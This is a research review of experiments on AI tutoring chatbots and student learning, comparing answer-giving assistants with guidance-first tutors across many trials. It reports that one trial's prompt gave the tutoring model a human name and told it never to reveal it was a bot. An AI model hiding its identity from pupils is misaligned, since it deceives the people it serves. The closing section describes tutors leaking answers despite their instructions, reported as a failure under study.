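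The recordings also suggest that explanations alone are not enough. Of the 25 people whose recordings the researchers had, 21 asked the assistant to explain something, and explanations were the most common request overall. The group still learned less on average. The instructions were partly responsible, because they told participants to work as fast as they could for a flat fee, and people in a hurry will read an explanation once and move on.

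### Why some trials found gains and others losses

Contractor and Reyes combined their own estimates with those of 13 other randomised experiments and found that giving learners AI produced an average gain of 0.18 SD, so harm is not the typical result. Individual results vary widely, and some of the gains come from tutors that teachers guided or researchers had adapted. Four differences between the trials explain much of the disagreement, though no experiment has varied all four.

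**How much the student already knows.** Worked-example research predicts that beginners need explanations most. The AI trials support this only partly. In Berlin, the tutor raised scores by about 0.35 SD among students who had done badly on a first test and 0.18 SD among the others, though this difference could be due to chance. At Middlebury, the students with the lowest college grades gained almost nothing from AI (0.05 SD), while the rest gained 0.19 to 0.29 SD.

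These results may not conflict. Nearly all the Middlebury students were beginners in their topic, including those with excellent grades, and students who are good at studying can ask a chatbot better questions. The beginners who most need an explanation may be least able to ask for a useful one. This is also a problem for guidance-first tutors, as the results for guided discovery suggested.

The studies differed in what students could gain by copying. In the Turkish trial, practice counted towards students' grades, and the chatbot could produce exactly what they had to hand in. The Berlin students had nothing to hand in, so a question to the tutor was useful only if the reply helped them understand the text. In the GPT-5 experiment, students had to make an attempt before they saw the answer.

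Laboratory experiments also fix how long people study. Contractor and Reyes warn that the gains they found are per unit of time, and that many students use AI to save time. At a Brazilian university, business students who prepared a presentation with ChatGPT spent 3.2 hours on it, compared with 5.8 hours for those who used other sources, and scored lower on a surprise test 45 days later. Records from ALEKS, a maths practice program, show a similar pattern. After ChatGPT came out, older students spent less time on text problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, than on problems with graphs. In supervised tests, their odds of solving the text problems fell by about 25% relative to the graph problems.

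**How closely practice resembles the test.** In the Turkish trial, students who copied an answer missed a chance to practice for the exam. The programmers likewise lost most on finding errors, which the assistant had spared them from practicing. At Middlebury and in Berlin, the tests covered facts and concepts in a text, so students gave up little relevant practice when a chatbot explained the text to them. Students therefore have more to lose from an answer-giving assistant when learning a procedure, such as finding the equation of a line, than when trying to understand a chapter.

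*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, published in November 2026 by Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford, sorts the research by whether the assistant explained or did the work. "Producing work" means having AI draft an essay or complete homework problems, and "learning support" means using it to learn new material or to guide one's own thinking. The team's repository held 1,686 papers on AI in education by the end of June. Of these, 52 met their standard for strong evidence of cause and effect, including 42 on tools for students.

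Walker and colleagues conclude that AI appears better for learning when students use it for support than when they use it to produce work, but that neither use improves learning consistently. Some studies of learning support found immediate gains from several kinds of tool, including Socratic tutors and ordinary chatbots that students used to study. Others found no advantage over textbooks, static materials or standard practice software. Few followed students for longer than a week. Most of the new studies took place in universities, and many of the papers are unreviewed preprints.

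The Stanford distinction is not the same as withholding versus giving answers. An ordinary chatbot supports learning when a student asks it why c has to be 13, and a guidance-first tutor can still do the work one step at a time, as GPT Tutor's rules allowed. The review also found that adding teaching features to a chatbot does not reliably help. In a trial with 241 German pupils in grades 7 to 9, prompts that encouraged learning strategies or stressed the subject's usefulness did no better than standard ChatGPT.

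Walker and colleagues cite the GPT-5 experiment and the Turkish trial as conflicting evidence about withholding answers, and suggest that the content of the help may explain the conflict. Teachers wrote the guidance for the Turkish tutor, while GPT-5 wrote its own hints. The review also compares GPT-5's immediate answers to those of an ordinary chatbot, but an ordinary chatbot will answer even students who haven't tried the problem.

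This difference may explain much of the conflict, since the students who copied in Turkey skipped the attempt, which the GPT-5 experiment required. Releasing the solution after a real attempt would be consistent with both results. But students in the GPT-5 experiment received a fixed $15 and had no grade at stake. With graded homework, some students would type a random guess to unlock the answer.

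## Guidance-first tutors in real courses

Unlike volunteers in an hour-long paid experiment, students in a real course have grades at stake, deadlines and other subjects, and they can ignore a tutor that annoys them. Six recent studies followed AI assistants in ordinary courses for between two lessons and a semester. None compared a guidance-first tutor with one that gives answers, so they are better evidence on whether these tutors work in a course than on whether withholding answers is the reason.

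| Course | How the assistant handled answers | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| School maths on the Eedi platform, UK, 2025 | Its prompt banned giving the answer, and a teacher checked every message | Human tutors working alone, and pre-written hints |
| Physics at Harvard, 2023 | It gave help one step at a time, after an attempt | A live active-learning class |
| Python in ten Taipei high schools, 2025 | It held back answers until the student had shown substantial effort | The same tutor, with problems in a fixed order |
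| An undergraduate quantitative course, 2026 | It asked questions instead of giving answers | The previous semester's students, who used a publisher's homework platform |
| Proof writing at Carnegie Mellon University | Its prompt banned final answers and complete proof steps, but students could press it for steps | Students in the same course who got access later |
| Courses across the University of Maryland, 2025 | It answered directly unless the instructor changed a setting | The same or similar courses without the assistant |

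### LearnLM with a teacher checking every message

Eedi is an online platform where British pupils answer short sets of multiple-choice maths questions. Each wrong option matches a common misconception, so a pupil's choice points to the likely mistake. Google and Eedi ran a trial that followed 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five secondary schools for seven weeks (McKee, Groot and colleagues, 2025, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*).

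When a pupil got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform offered help and then set the same question again. For help, 91 pupils got a pre-written hint about the misconception and the other 74 got a chat with a tutor. For each chat, the platform chose at random whether a human tutor would write the messages alone or check drafts by LearnLM, Google's model trained to follow teaching instructions. Tutors could send a draft as it was, edit it or replace it. All 17 tutors were qualified teachers, and they worked both with and without drafts.

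LearnLM, then running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, received the question, the pupil's wrong choice, the misconception behind it and an explanation of the correct answer. Its prompt specified a "clipped, Socratic style" with one question at a time, and ended with an instruction not to give the answer.

The tutors sent 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged, or 76.4% counting those in which they changed only one or two characters, usually to remove an emoji. They found five factual errors and nothing harmful in the drafts. The table shows how often pupils answered correctly after each kind of help, adjusted for their earlier performance.

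| Correct answers after help | Pre-written hint | Human tutor alone | LearnLM with a human tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The first two rows are weak evidence of learning, because a pupil who has just talked a question through with a teacher will usually get it right on the second try. The third row is a better test, because the next unit covers a new topic that builds on the last one and the pupil starts it without help. Pupils who had needed no help in the previous unit got the question in that row right 69.0% of the time, so those who had chatted with LearnLM nearly caught up with them.

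LearnLM's lead of 5.5 points over human tutors is uncertain. Given the data and the statistical model, there is a 95% chance that the true difference lies between -1.4 and +12.4 points (the 95% credible interval). McKee and colleagues estimate a 93.6% probability that LearnLM was better by any amount, however small. A conventional significance test would give a p-value of roughly 0.12. The paper calls the advantage "clear", which is stronger than these numbers support.

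The comparison also covers only sessions after which the pupil went on to the next unit the same day, which was 70% of LearnLM's sessions and 75% of the human tutors'. If weaker pupils stopped more often after a LearnLM session, the gap would look larger than it was. Some tutors also said they had picked up new ways of questioning from LearnLM's drafts, which would make the gap look smaller if they used them when tutoring alone.

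### Why the tutors cut the questioning short

The tutors edited or rewrote 926 of LearnLM's drafts. They changed 44.3% of these, about one in nine of all the messages LearnLM wrote, to adjust the pace of the conversation, typically to let a pupil who had found the answer move on. All five tutors the researchers interviewed raised the problem. LearnLM would ask a pupil with the right answer to explain it, and the pupil would ask to leave. One tutor said that pupils often "just got frustrated" and lost all interest in the question.

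In one case, a pupil had chosen the correct option and LearnLM's draft asked for an explanation in the pupil's own words. The human tutor replaced the question with an explanation that the whole expression p - 3 has to be multiplied by 4. Under the ICAP framework, the question would have taught more than the explanation because it asked the pupil to produce something, but it teaches nothing if the pupil stops reading. The prompt didn't settle which was better, since it allowed the model either to send a pupil with the right answer back to the lesson or to "dig deeper" in case the answer was a guess.

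Nobody tested whether the tutors' decisions to stop were good for learning. The trial shows that LearnLM's questions worked about as well as a human tutor when an experienced teacher could replace any of them. LearnLM alone might have done worse or made more pupils lose patience.

The pupils may also have been more patient than they would be with a chatbot. They knew from the consent process that tutors might use AI, but the screen looked the same in both kinds of chat. The prompt gave the model a human name and told it never to let pupils know it was a bot. It also included a sample reply to a rude pupil, asking the pupil to remember that they were speaking to a real person.

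### A physics lesson at home

No teacher checked the Harvard tutor's messages, and its developers put their teaching decisions into its instructions beforehand. Gregory Kestin and Kelly Miller led the study of 194 students in Kestin's physics course for life sciences majors in autumn 2023. According to Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024), the team wrote separate instructions for each lesson so that the tutor would behave like an experienced instructor.

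In this crossover trial, one group studied a week's topic at home with the tutor while the other went to class, and the groups swapped the following week. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning: a re-analysis*, a blog post that works through the researchers' published data, shows two records for each student, one per format, each with a test before and after the lesson. Because every student tried both formats, a difference in ability between the groups could not explain the result.

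Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, found gains of 0.73 to 1.3 SD favouring the tutor. Students spent a median of 49 minutes with it, compared with about 60 in class. The gain is more impressive because the class used active learning, in which students work on problems instead of listening to a lecture. This is already one of the better ways to teach physics.

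Potkalitsky's *What Are We Buying When We Buy an AI Tutor?* describes the tutor as having correct solutions in advance, requiring an attempt before explaining anything, and releasing help one step at a time. On the line problem, such a tutor might ask for an attempt, explain why the new line has the same slope, and wait for the student to use that before mentioning the point (-2, 3). This differs from how GPT Tutor withheld the solution in Turkey. The rule limits how much help arrives at once, and a student who keeps working will eventually see most of the solution.

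GPT Tutor could also give the next step, yet its users learned no more than students without AI. The two trials differ in ways that could explain this. In Turkey, a teacher had already taught the topic, and students used the chatbot only for help with practice problems that they handed in for a grade. At Harvard, the tutor delivered the lesson, and the researchers proctored the sessions over Zoom, according to KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time*.

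The Harvard result covers two lessons, with tests that the researchers wrote on the same material and gave straight afterwards. In evaluations of older tutoring software, locally written tests tended to show larger effects than standardised ones. Potkalitsky reads the trial as evidence for a tightly structured tutor matched to a short-term test, not as evidence that AI is better than classrooms in general, which seems right. KQED reports that the tutor helped with basic problems but not advanced ones.

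### One tutor, two orders of problems

A longer trial ran in Taipei from January to June 2025. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues taught Python to students from ten high schools, who practised on a platform with a built-in chatbot tutor. The tutor was prompted to avoid giving answers unless a student had first shown substantial effort. In one exchange, a student who had to write code that detects odd numbers asked for the solution, then said they had no idea. The tutor suggested using the remainder and confirmed that an "if" statement would help. When the student demanded the answer, the tutor went back to asking what they had tried.

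The platform also made it harder to avoid the work by disabling copying and pasting and requiring students to solve each problem before they could see the next. Students could submit as many solutions as they liked without penalty.

All of this was the same for everyone. The researchers randomly assigned individual students to either a fixed sequence of problems, running from easy to hard, or a sequence that an algorithm adjusted to them. The algorithm worked as follows:

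1. It estimated the student's starting level, the highest level the student could reach in the module, and how fast the student learned. The first estimates came from a survey and from earlier modules.
2. After each problem, it updated these estimates. A language model judged from the student's code how many serious attempts the problem had taken, and from the chat how well the student had used the tutor.
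3. It simulated many possible sequences of further problems, found the one that led to the best predicted performance, and set the first problem from it. Then it repeated the process.

The second step uses a guidance-first tutor in an unusual way. Software that counts only right and wrong answers helps little in a programming course, because beginners rarely get code right the first time, often just because of a typing error. A student who asks what the difference is between two commands reveals much more about what they understand than one who asks for the answer.

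At the end of the course, students took a written exam in person without AI. Those with the personalised sequence scored 0.15 SD higher, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. The researchers say this equals six to nine months of schooling by some estimates, but Hamsa Bastani, one of the senior researchers, acknowledged in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton that such conversions are rough. The researchers' analysis suggests that these students did better because they were more engaged while practising.

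The result covers 770 of the 1,047 students. The researchers excluded those who dropped out, those flagged for cheating and some whose programme was not comparable. Dropout did not differ significantly between the groups. All the students were volunteers working towards a government-endorsed certificate. According to The Hechinger Report, students new to Python gained more from the personalised sequence, while those with experience did just as well with the fixed one.

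Because both groups had the same tutor, the trial can't show whether withholding answers helped students. It does show that the choice of problems matters even with the same tutor. Oreopoulos and colleagues found a similar pattern in a maths experiment with more than 6,000 middle-school students, where a tutor designed to avoid direct answers worked best alongside the mastery routine. FutureEd, which covers education research, reports that on a test a week later, students who had both scored about 3 percentage points higher than those who did conventional computer practice.

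### Homework in two university courses

*Structured AI Socratic Homework in Higher Education* (Zabelina, 2026) reports a small pilot that replaced ordinary homework with Socratic conversations. It compared 76 students who had these conversations in spring 2026 with 84 who took the same course the previous autumn and used a publisher's homework platform. The instructor, grader and exams were the same. The Socratic group scored 0.26 SD higher, but with groups of this size the plausible range runs from about -0.05 to +0.57, so chance could explain the difference. The students in the two semesters may also have differed, since they weren't randomly assigned. The study is more useful as a record of how to write the prompt, which went through twelve rounds of revision.

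The study of a proof course at Carnegie Mellon University is about the same size, but partly randomised. Students there had two AI tools for their homework. One was a chatbot, based on a 2024 version of GPT-4o and prompted to use Socratic questions and partial hints and to avoid giving final answers or complete proof steps. The other had no chat window and gave feedback only on written proofs that students had submitted, using the instructor's solution as a reference.

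In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 75 students access to both tools after the first midterm and made 78 others wait until after the second. While only the first group had access, its homework scores were 2.56 points higher, after adjusting for earlier homework. On the second midterm, which students took without AI, the early group scored 2.47 points lower, but the plausible range runs from -5.60 to +0.66, so the tools may have made no difference to exam scores.

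The trial found better homework but no detectable gain on the exam, as in Turkey with GPT Tutor. It cannot separate the effects of the two tools, because students received them together. Students who were waiting for the tools could also use ChatGPT or anything else for their homework, so the comparison group may have used AI too.

After the second midterm, all students could use the chatbot and the homework feedback tool as much as they liked, so this part of the study is correlational. Every 100 messages a student sent to the chatbot were associated with a score 3.02 points lower on the third midterm, controlling for the student's confidence and second midterm score. Use of the homework feedback tool had a slightly positive association with the score, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.13).

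Chen and colleagues recommend against using an open-ended chatbot as a tutor and suggest tools that require an attempt first. The recommendation is sensible given the GPT-5 feedback experiment and the Harvard tutor, but this part of the study supports it only weakly. Less confident students used both tools more. The third midterm presumably covered newer material, and students who found that material hard would probably ask the chatbot more questions and also score lower. Their scores on the second midterm would not fully account for this. The researchers also point out that an association for one tool but not the other does not establish that the tools had different effects.

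Their transcripts do show how the chatbot could end up doing the student's work. In one conversation about a divisibility proof, it began with guiding questions. When the student replied "I don't know, tell me", it gave the substitution, and when the student asked for the answer outright, it gave the factorisation. It kept asking the student to explain each step, but by then the student had most of the proof. Of the 106 students who used the chatbot, 51 had at least one session that opened with a request for an answer or a complete solution.

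In another conversation, the student engaged as a guidance-first tutor intends, but the chatbot misdiagnosed their mistake. The problem was to count the five-card hands with exactly two jacks. The student chose two of the four jacks, then three different ranks for the other cards, then a suit for each. This gives 84,480 hands instead of the correct 103,776 because it leaves out hands in which two or three of the other cards have the same rank. The chatbot suggested the opposite mistake, that the method counted some hands more than once. When the student said they weren't sure, the chatbot repeated the wrong diagnosis. A hint based on a wrong diagnosis is worse than simply giving the answer, because the student can at least check an answer.

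Chen and colleagues propose an experiment comparing a chatbot that gives answers, one that gives hints, and feedback on submitted attempts, all using the same model. They cite a shorter 2026 experiment by Bassner and colleagues that came close to this design. It compared a hint-based programming tutor called Iris with unrestricted ChatGPT and with no AI during a 90-minute exercise. Both AI groups did better on the exercise, but neither gained significantly more knowledge than the group without AI.

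### The assistant that few Maryland students opened

The most discouraging result, from the University of Maryland, has the least to do with withholding answers. The university had developed a study assistant and was considering offering it to all 40,000 of its students. According to *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026), the provost first asked Jing Liu, who directs a research centre on education data there, to study it.

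Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, recruited 30 instructors with 2,379 undergraduates for the autumn semester of 2025. They grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses and randomly chose half to add the assistant to their course sites, while the other half taught as usual. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and drew on course materials the instructor had selected.

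Where the researchers could compare sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower with the assistant. Students also viewed fewer pages on the course site (a drop of 0.37 SD), were active there on fewer days (0.51 SD), and took part less in online activities such as quizzes, discussions and assignments (0.90 SD). Across all the courses, including those compared only with similar courses, the estimated loss in grades was 0.27 SD. Another version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, put the loss at 0.29 SD, which was not significant at the usual threshold. The loss was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their families to attend college as for others.

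The assistant, which the paper calls a tutor, mostly gave answers. Instructors could choose between a direct mode, which gave a correct answer immediately, and a tutor mode, which guided students towards it. The direct mode was the default, and only two instructors had the tutor mode on at the end of the semester. Students mainly used the assistant to look things up. Of their requests, 73.8% were for information, explanations or solutions, and 0.7% were for feedback on their own work. Liu and her colleagues state that their findings apply to the assistant as they set it up, not to tutoring with more guidance.

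It is also doubtful that the assistant caused the losses. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, a response to the paper, education professor Bartanen (2026) points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever opened the assistant, and about 40% of those used it only once. Most of the use came from one or two science courses. Bartanen argues that a tool so few students used should have had almost no effect on average, so the large losses lack "face validity".

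The size of the loss supports this. If the whole loss of 0.37 SD came from the 15% of students who used the assistant, they would have lost about 2.5 SD on average, enough to take a typical student to the bottom 1% of the class. With the smaller estimate of 0.27 SD, they would still have lost 1.8 SD on average. No trial of an AI assistant has found an effect close to that size, and most of these students had only a few sessions.

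The assistant could have done harm without being used if its presence changed how students or instructors behaved. For example, a student who sees an official AI tool on the course site may decide that using ChatGPT for coursework is acceptable. The researchers mention the wider AI environment at the university, but the trial did not measure what students did outside the course site.

Chance differences between instructors are a simpler explanation. The trial randomised 30 instructors rather than their 2,379 students, and the instructors decided how strictly to grade and how many quizzes and discussions to put online. If a few of the instructors with the assistant happened to set fewer online activities, recorded participation would have fallen however their students used AI. Random assignment makes such differences equally likely in either direction, but with 15 instructors in each group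 they can be large.

Low use is a problem for guidance-first tutors too. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year randomised trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Khanmigo was set to coach students instead of answering. The gains were only 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year, and the researchers concluded that the main obstacle was getting students to use it.

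More students took part when teachers assigned the work. In Arizona, schools gave about 6,000 middle-school students access to Goblins, a maths practice site with an AI tutor, and teachers chose which problems to set. Barshay reports that half of the students solved at least two problems a week, and that these students scored 0.11 SD higher on a state test than similar students who used Goblins less. But nobody assigned students to use Goblins more or less, so those who practised more might have done well anyway.

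## What students choose, and how they use other chatbots afterwards

Students can leave a guidance-first tutor at any time, either by turning off a commercial chatbot's tutoring mode or by asking an ordinary chatbot to solve the problem. They also go on using ordinary chatbots after a course ends. A tutor that withholds answers therefore does little good if students abandon it, and its lasting value depends on whether they use other chatbots better afterwards. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites a survey in which 54% of college students in science, technology, engineering and maths used AI to support their own reasoning and 46% used it as a shortcut to answers.

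### A button that shows the solution

In *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails*, Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues (2025) let students choose whether to get the answer from the tutor. In one weekly lab in autumn 2024, 885 students at a university in the Australasian region worked on three short C programming problems with an assistant that explained ideas but would not write code. Once they had started a chat, they could also press a "See Solution" button, and GPT-4o, the model behind the assistant, would write out the answer with an explanation. The lecturer had told them they were welcome to use the button.

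Half of the students pressed the button for at least one problem, and 14% pressed it for all three. The share who used it was about half whatever day they started work, except for those who started on the first day (35%). The weakest quarter of the class made 52% of its solution requests on the last day, but also 52% of its code submissions, so these students were simply working later.

Students who used the button for one or two problems did as well on the supervised exams as those who never used it, with averages of 72 to 73. Those who used it for all three averaged 66. Weaker students need more help, so this doesn't show that the solutions held anyone back.

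Students most often pressed the button because they were stuck or wanted to check their work, and some worked backwards from the solution to understand it. Others were short of time or curious about what the model would write. A few admitted they lacked self-control, and one asked the researchers not to "give us the option to be lazy". Students who never pressed it mostly wanted to solve the problems themselves. Some found the hints sufficient, and some felt that looking would be cheating, although it was allowed.

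The 50% figure may be too high for a better tutor. The solution button had access to the problem statement but the restricted assistant did not, so some students may have given up after vague hints that a better-informed assistant would not have given. The three problems were also worth only 0.1% of the course grade, so students had little reason to cheat or to struggle.

### Students who wanted more code

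Students in the early classroom trials also asked for more direct help. *CodeAid* (Kazemitabaar, Henley and colleagues, 2024) describes a programming assistant available to about 700 students in a 12-week C course. It answered questions, marked likely errors and outlined programs in plain language, but was designed never to show a working solution. In a random sample of 1,749 requests, 10% were for finished code. Students who gave low ratings often complained about the lack of example code.

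Students also complained about mistakes. CodeAid's answers to general questions were correct 91% of the time, and students rated them 4.0 out of 5. Its suggestions for fixing code were correct 63% of the time, and students rated those 2.7. A student who leaves such a tool may want a finished solution or just a correct hint.

Although the course had told students to avoid ChatGPT, an anonymous survey of 200 students afterwards found that 38% had used both CodeAid and ChatGPT and 19% had used only ChatGPT, while 23% had used only CodeAid. Students liked ChatGPT for its code examples, fuller answers and easier interface, and because it accepted longer inputs. Those who had used both said they learned more about C from ChatGPT. Others thought it did too much for them, and some wanted hints rather than answers.

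### After six weeks with a Socratic tutor

The longest follow-up of students who moved from a guidance-first tutor to an ordinary chatbot comes from EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?*, studied paid volunteers in a graduate course on mobile robotics. They randomly assigned the students to one of two tutors, both built on GPT-5 and the course materials:

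- The Socratic tutor replied with open questions that asked students to clarify and extend their reasoning, and gave no direct solutions.
- The prompt-refinement tutor checked each request before answering it. If a request was vague, or asked for a solution without showing any thought, the tutor explained the problem and suggested two better versions. It replied only when the request was good enough.

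Students used their tutor in three lab sessions over six weeks. Each session had a short test, 75 minutes of programming and another test. The analysis covers the 66 of the course's 172 students who attended the third session. In the three-week group project that followed, 52 students chose to use a version of the course chatbot without either tutor's restrictions.

In the first session, students with the Socratic tutor scored about 0.8 SD lower on the programming tasks. In the second and third sessions there was no reliable difference, perhaps because the students had got used to being questioned.

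Learning followed a similar pattern. The two groups gained about equally in the first two sessions, and in the third the Socratic group improved by 0.72 SD more (p = 0.01). But it had started that session 0.52 SD behind, so it finished only about 0.2 SD ahead. A group that scores unusually low on one test tends to do better on the next, which probably accounts for some of the gain.

The researchers also sorted students by what they typed. In the third lab session, students with the two tutors wrote similar kinds of requests. In the project, where the chatbot would do whatever they asked, they did not:

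| Main way of using the unrestricted chatbot | After the Socratic tutor | After the prompt-refinement tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for code, in clear and specific requests | 14 | 11 |
| Asking for explanations, in clear and specific requests | 13 | 4 |
| Asking it to find errors, in vague requests | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 29 | 23 |

After using the Socratic tutor, 45% of students mainly asked for explanations, compared with 17% after using the prompt-refinement tutor. The difference in the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.017), though some categories included only a handful of students. The prompt-refinement tutor was designed to teach good prompting, yet it left students with poorer habits. One possible reason is that students copied 17 of its 35 suggested requests unchanged in the third session.

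At the end of the project, two experts questioned each group of four for 45 minutes about the theory behind its work. Groups with more students who asked for explanations did better than groups with more students who asked vaguely about errors (p = 0.025). Students chose how they asked, and those who already cared about understanding the theory would probably ask for more explanations. Brender and colleagues did not find that groups with more members who had used the Socratic tutor did better.

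Students who used the Socratic tutor rated it about half an SD lower than the other group rated theirs, both for helping them learn and for helping them write useful prompts. They also rated it less effective for solving the task, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.09).

The study had no group with an answer-giving assistant, so it can't show how such an assistant would have affected students' learning or habits. It also had no group without a tutor, so it can't show that the Socratic tutor improved habits. The results would look the same whether the Socratic tutor taught students to ask for reasons or the prompt-refinement tutor made students worse at asking questions by rewriting so many of them.

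Habits learned with a structured chatbot may not last. In an earlier study from the same laboratory, *Structured Prompts, Better Outcomes?* (Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues, 2025), 26 robotics students wrote requests to a chatbot through a form, while 32 others used ChatGPT freely. The form led to clearer requests for code, but the improvement disappeared in the next session, when everyone used ordinary ChatGPT. Of the students who had used the form, 60% wanted to use only ChatGPT in future, and 12% wanted to use only the form.

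### Advice on how to use a chatbot

If restrictions on the chatbot do not last, teachers can try to influence students directly. Gallegos (2026), in *Guidance Over Adoption*, tried this by emailing students in a required econometrics course at a Chilean university in the second half of 2025. He had built an assistant inside ChatGPT from ten semesters of lecture notes, problem sets and exams, and every student could open it from the course website.

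Before the midterm, a randomly chosen third of the students received three emails that introduced the assistant and encouraged them to use it. In this group, the share who had used it was 11 percentage points higher than the 51% among the other students. The group's midterm grades were only 0.05 SD higher, which could easily be chance. Because everyone already had access, the experiment measured the effect of persuading more students to use the assistant.

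Before the final exam, Gallegos randomized the students again and sent about half of them three emails on how to study with the assistant. The emails recommended step-by-step reasoning, gave students prompts for generating practice questions and feedback, and told them to check the answers. These students scored 0.22 SD higher on the final, and 77% passed it, compared with 65% of the others. Among business students, whose exam had separate open-question and multiple-choice parts, the gain came from the open questions, with almost none on multiple choice.

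These results don't clearly show that advice works better than encouragement, because the plausible range for the midterm effect, about -0.17 to +0.28 SD, includes the gain on the final. The final also decided whether students could move on to the master's stage, so they had more reason to act on an email. The advice could have helped even without the assistant, since practice questions and step-by-step reasoning are good ways to study with or without AI. However, 35% of students who were not meant to get the advice reported seeing it, through friends or the emails themselves, which would have made its measured effect smaller.

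### Feedback on how much help people take

In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce cognitive offloading while leaving the answers available. In August 2026, 704 British adults recruited online practised ten fraction problems and then solved six without help. Most had an assistant whose system prompt told it to give guidance by default but, unlike GPT Tutor's, required it to supply the complete answer the first time someone explicitly asked.

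After each problem, some people also received feedback that a language model wrote from their chat. It described how they had used the assistant, what this meant for their own practice, and something to watch for in the next problem. It didn't tell them to ask for less. Others earned 10 points for a correct answer with no help or only guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the complete answer. The points had no cash value.

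| Group | Practice problems on which people asked for the complete answer | Score on the unassisted test |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | n/a | 65% |
| Assistant only | 18% | 62% |
| Assistant and feedback | 13% | 67% |
| Assistant and points | 15% | 58% |
| Assistant, feedback and points | 10% | 64% |

The feedback reduced requests for complete answers and raised test scores. The two groups that received it averaged about 66%, compared with 60% for the two groups that had the assistant without it. The evidence for both effects is borderline. Maier and colleagues had planned one-sided tests, which check for an effect only in the expected direction, and these gave p-values of about 0.03. Ordinary two-sided tests would give 0.05 for the requests and 0.06 for the scores.

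Just under 40% of people asked for a complete answer at least once, whether or not they received feedback. Feedback made those who asked less likely to do so again on the next problem (56% with feedback, 70% without). The points made people use the assistant less overall, but did not reliably reduce requests for complete answers or improve scores.

Even with feedback, people did no better than those who had practised without AI, so the best result was again no harm, as with GPT Tutor in Turkey. The assistant without feedback did little harm either, since 62% and 65% are too close to tell apart. Maier and colleagues suggest that having to ask for the answer was enough of an obstacle. In the fraction experiments by Liu, Christian and colleagues, most people who used the assistant did so mainly to get answers.

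### Does strictness drive students away?

Maier and colleagues kept the answers available partly because people may get around a chatbot that refuses. Many designers and teachers share this worry. Lecturers who commented on CodeAid pointed out that ChatGPT was one click away, and Kapoor and colleagues built their solution button for the same reason. Both *Designing Against Deskilling* and the 2026 EPFL paper cite Kapoor's study to support the claim that users get around restrictions. But the students in that study pressed a button that the lecturer had invited them to press, and Kapoor and colleagues did not measure how many went to ChatGPT.

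In the most direct test, *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (2026), Eastwood, Denny and colleagues randomly gave 132 students in an introductory Python course one of four assistants based on GPT-4o. None was allowed to write a complete solution. Two could reply only with guiding questions, and two gave short, direct explanations. One of each kind could see the problem and the student's code, and the other could see only the chat.

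Afterwards, 20 students (15%) said they had also used another chatbot. This included 7 of the 30 students (23%) whose Socratic assistant could see their code and 13 of the 102 (13%) in the other three groups, but the differences between the four groups could easily be chance (p = 0.48). Of the reasons students gave, 17 concerned inadequate guidance and 4 concerned going in circles. These students turned to another chatbot because of the help they got, but both complaints could result from a loosely written prompt as well as from withholding answers.

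The experiment probably undercounts students who left, because the researchers excluded anyone who had not used the assigned assistant, including any student who went straight to ChatGPT. They also had to rely on students' own reports. All four assistants withheld the solution, so the results can't show whether students would have stayed with one that gave it.

Students rated the Socratic assistant that could see their code lower for helping them finish, at 3.5 out of 5 compared with 4.1 to 4.3 for the others. Students with Socratic assistants also showed no better understanding. When asked to explain a bug they had just fixed, about half of them could do so fully, compared with 61% and 67% in the two groups that received direct explanations, though these differences were not significant.

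Other studies give indirect evidence on whether students leave strict tutors for other chatbots. In the Chinese analytics courses, students given standard ChatGPT used it more often than students given the guided version used theirs, but no student was given both. The CodeAid survey shows that students used ChatGPT alongside a restricted tool, but not how many would have done so anyway. In Chile, 95% of students who weren't sent the study advice used a general AI tool. The advice increased use of the course assistant but didn't change that share. Most students in such a course already use another chatbot, whether or not their tutor is strict.

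It is still unknown whether stricter tutors make students turn to other chatbots more often. If the true rates were 23% and 13%, as in the Python course, an experiment would need about 230 students in each group to detect the difference reliably, and the largest group in that study had 37.

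## Whether the tutor keeps withholding across a session

A student who keeps working with a guidance-first tutor may still get the answer out of it. The system prompt tells the tutor not to give the full solution, but language models don't always follow instructions, and a homework session gives the tutor many chances to give it away. Researchers have mostly tested this with simulated students played by other language models.

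### How a session goes wrong

The most obvious failure is answer leakage, in which the tutor reveals the solution although its instructions forbid it. This can happen even when the student doesn't push for the answer. In an example from *SafeTutors* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026), a student solving 3x + 5 = 20 asks whether x is 2. If the tutor replies that x is 5 and shows the working, its reply is correct and clear but leaves the student nothing to do.

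A hint can also give away the answer without stating it, as when a tutor does every step of the line problem except the last addition. A test that checks only for the final equation would miss this leak.

A tutor may also follow its instructions at first but stop as the conversation gets longer. Shao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Scaffolding Collapse in Socratic Tutors via Representation Alignment*, call this "scaffolding collapse". They describe tutors that reveal the answer, explain too much, stop asking questions, leave a student's misconception uncorrected or drop the role of tutor.

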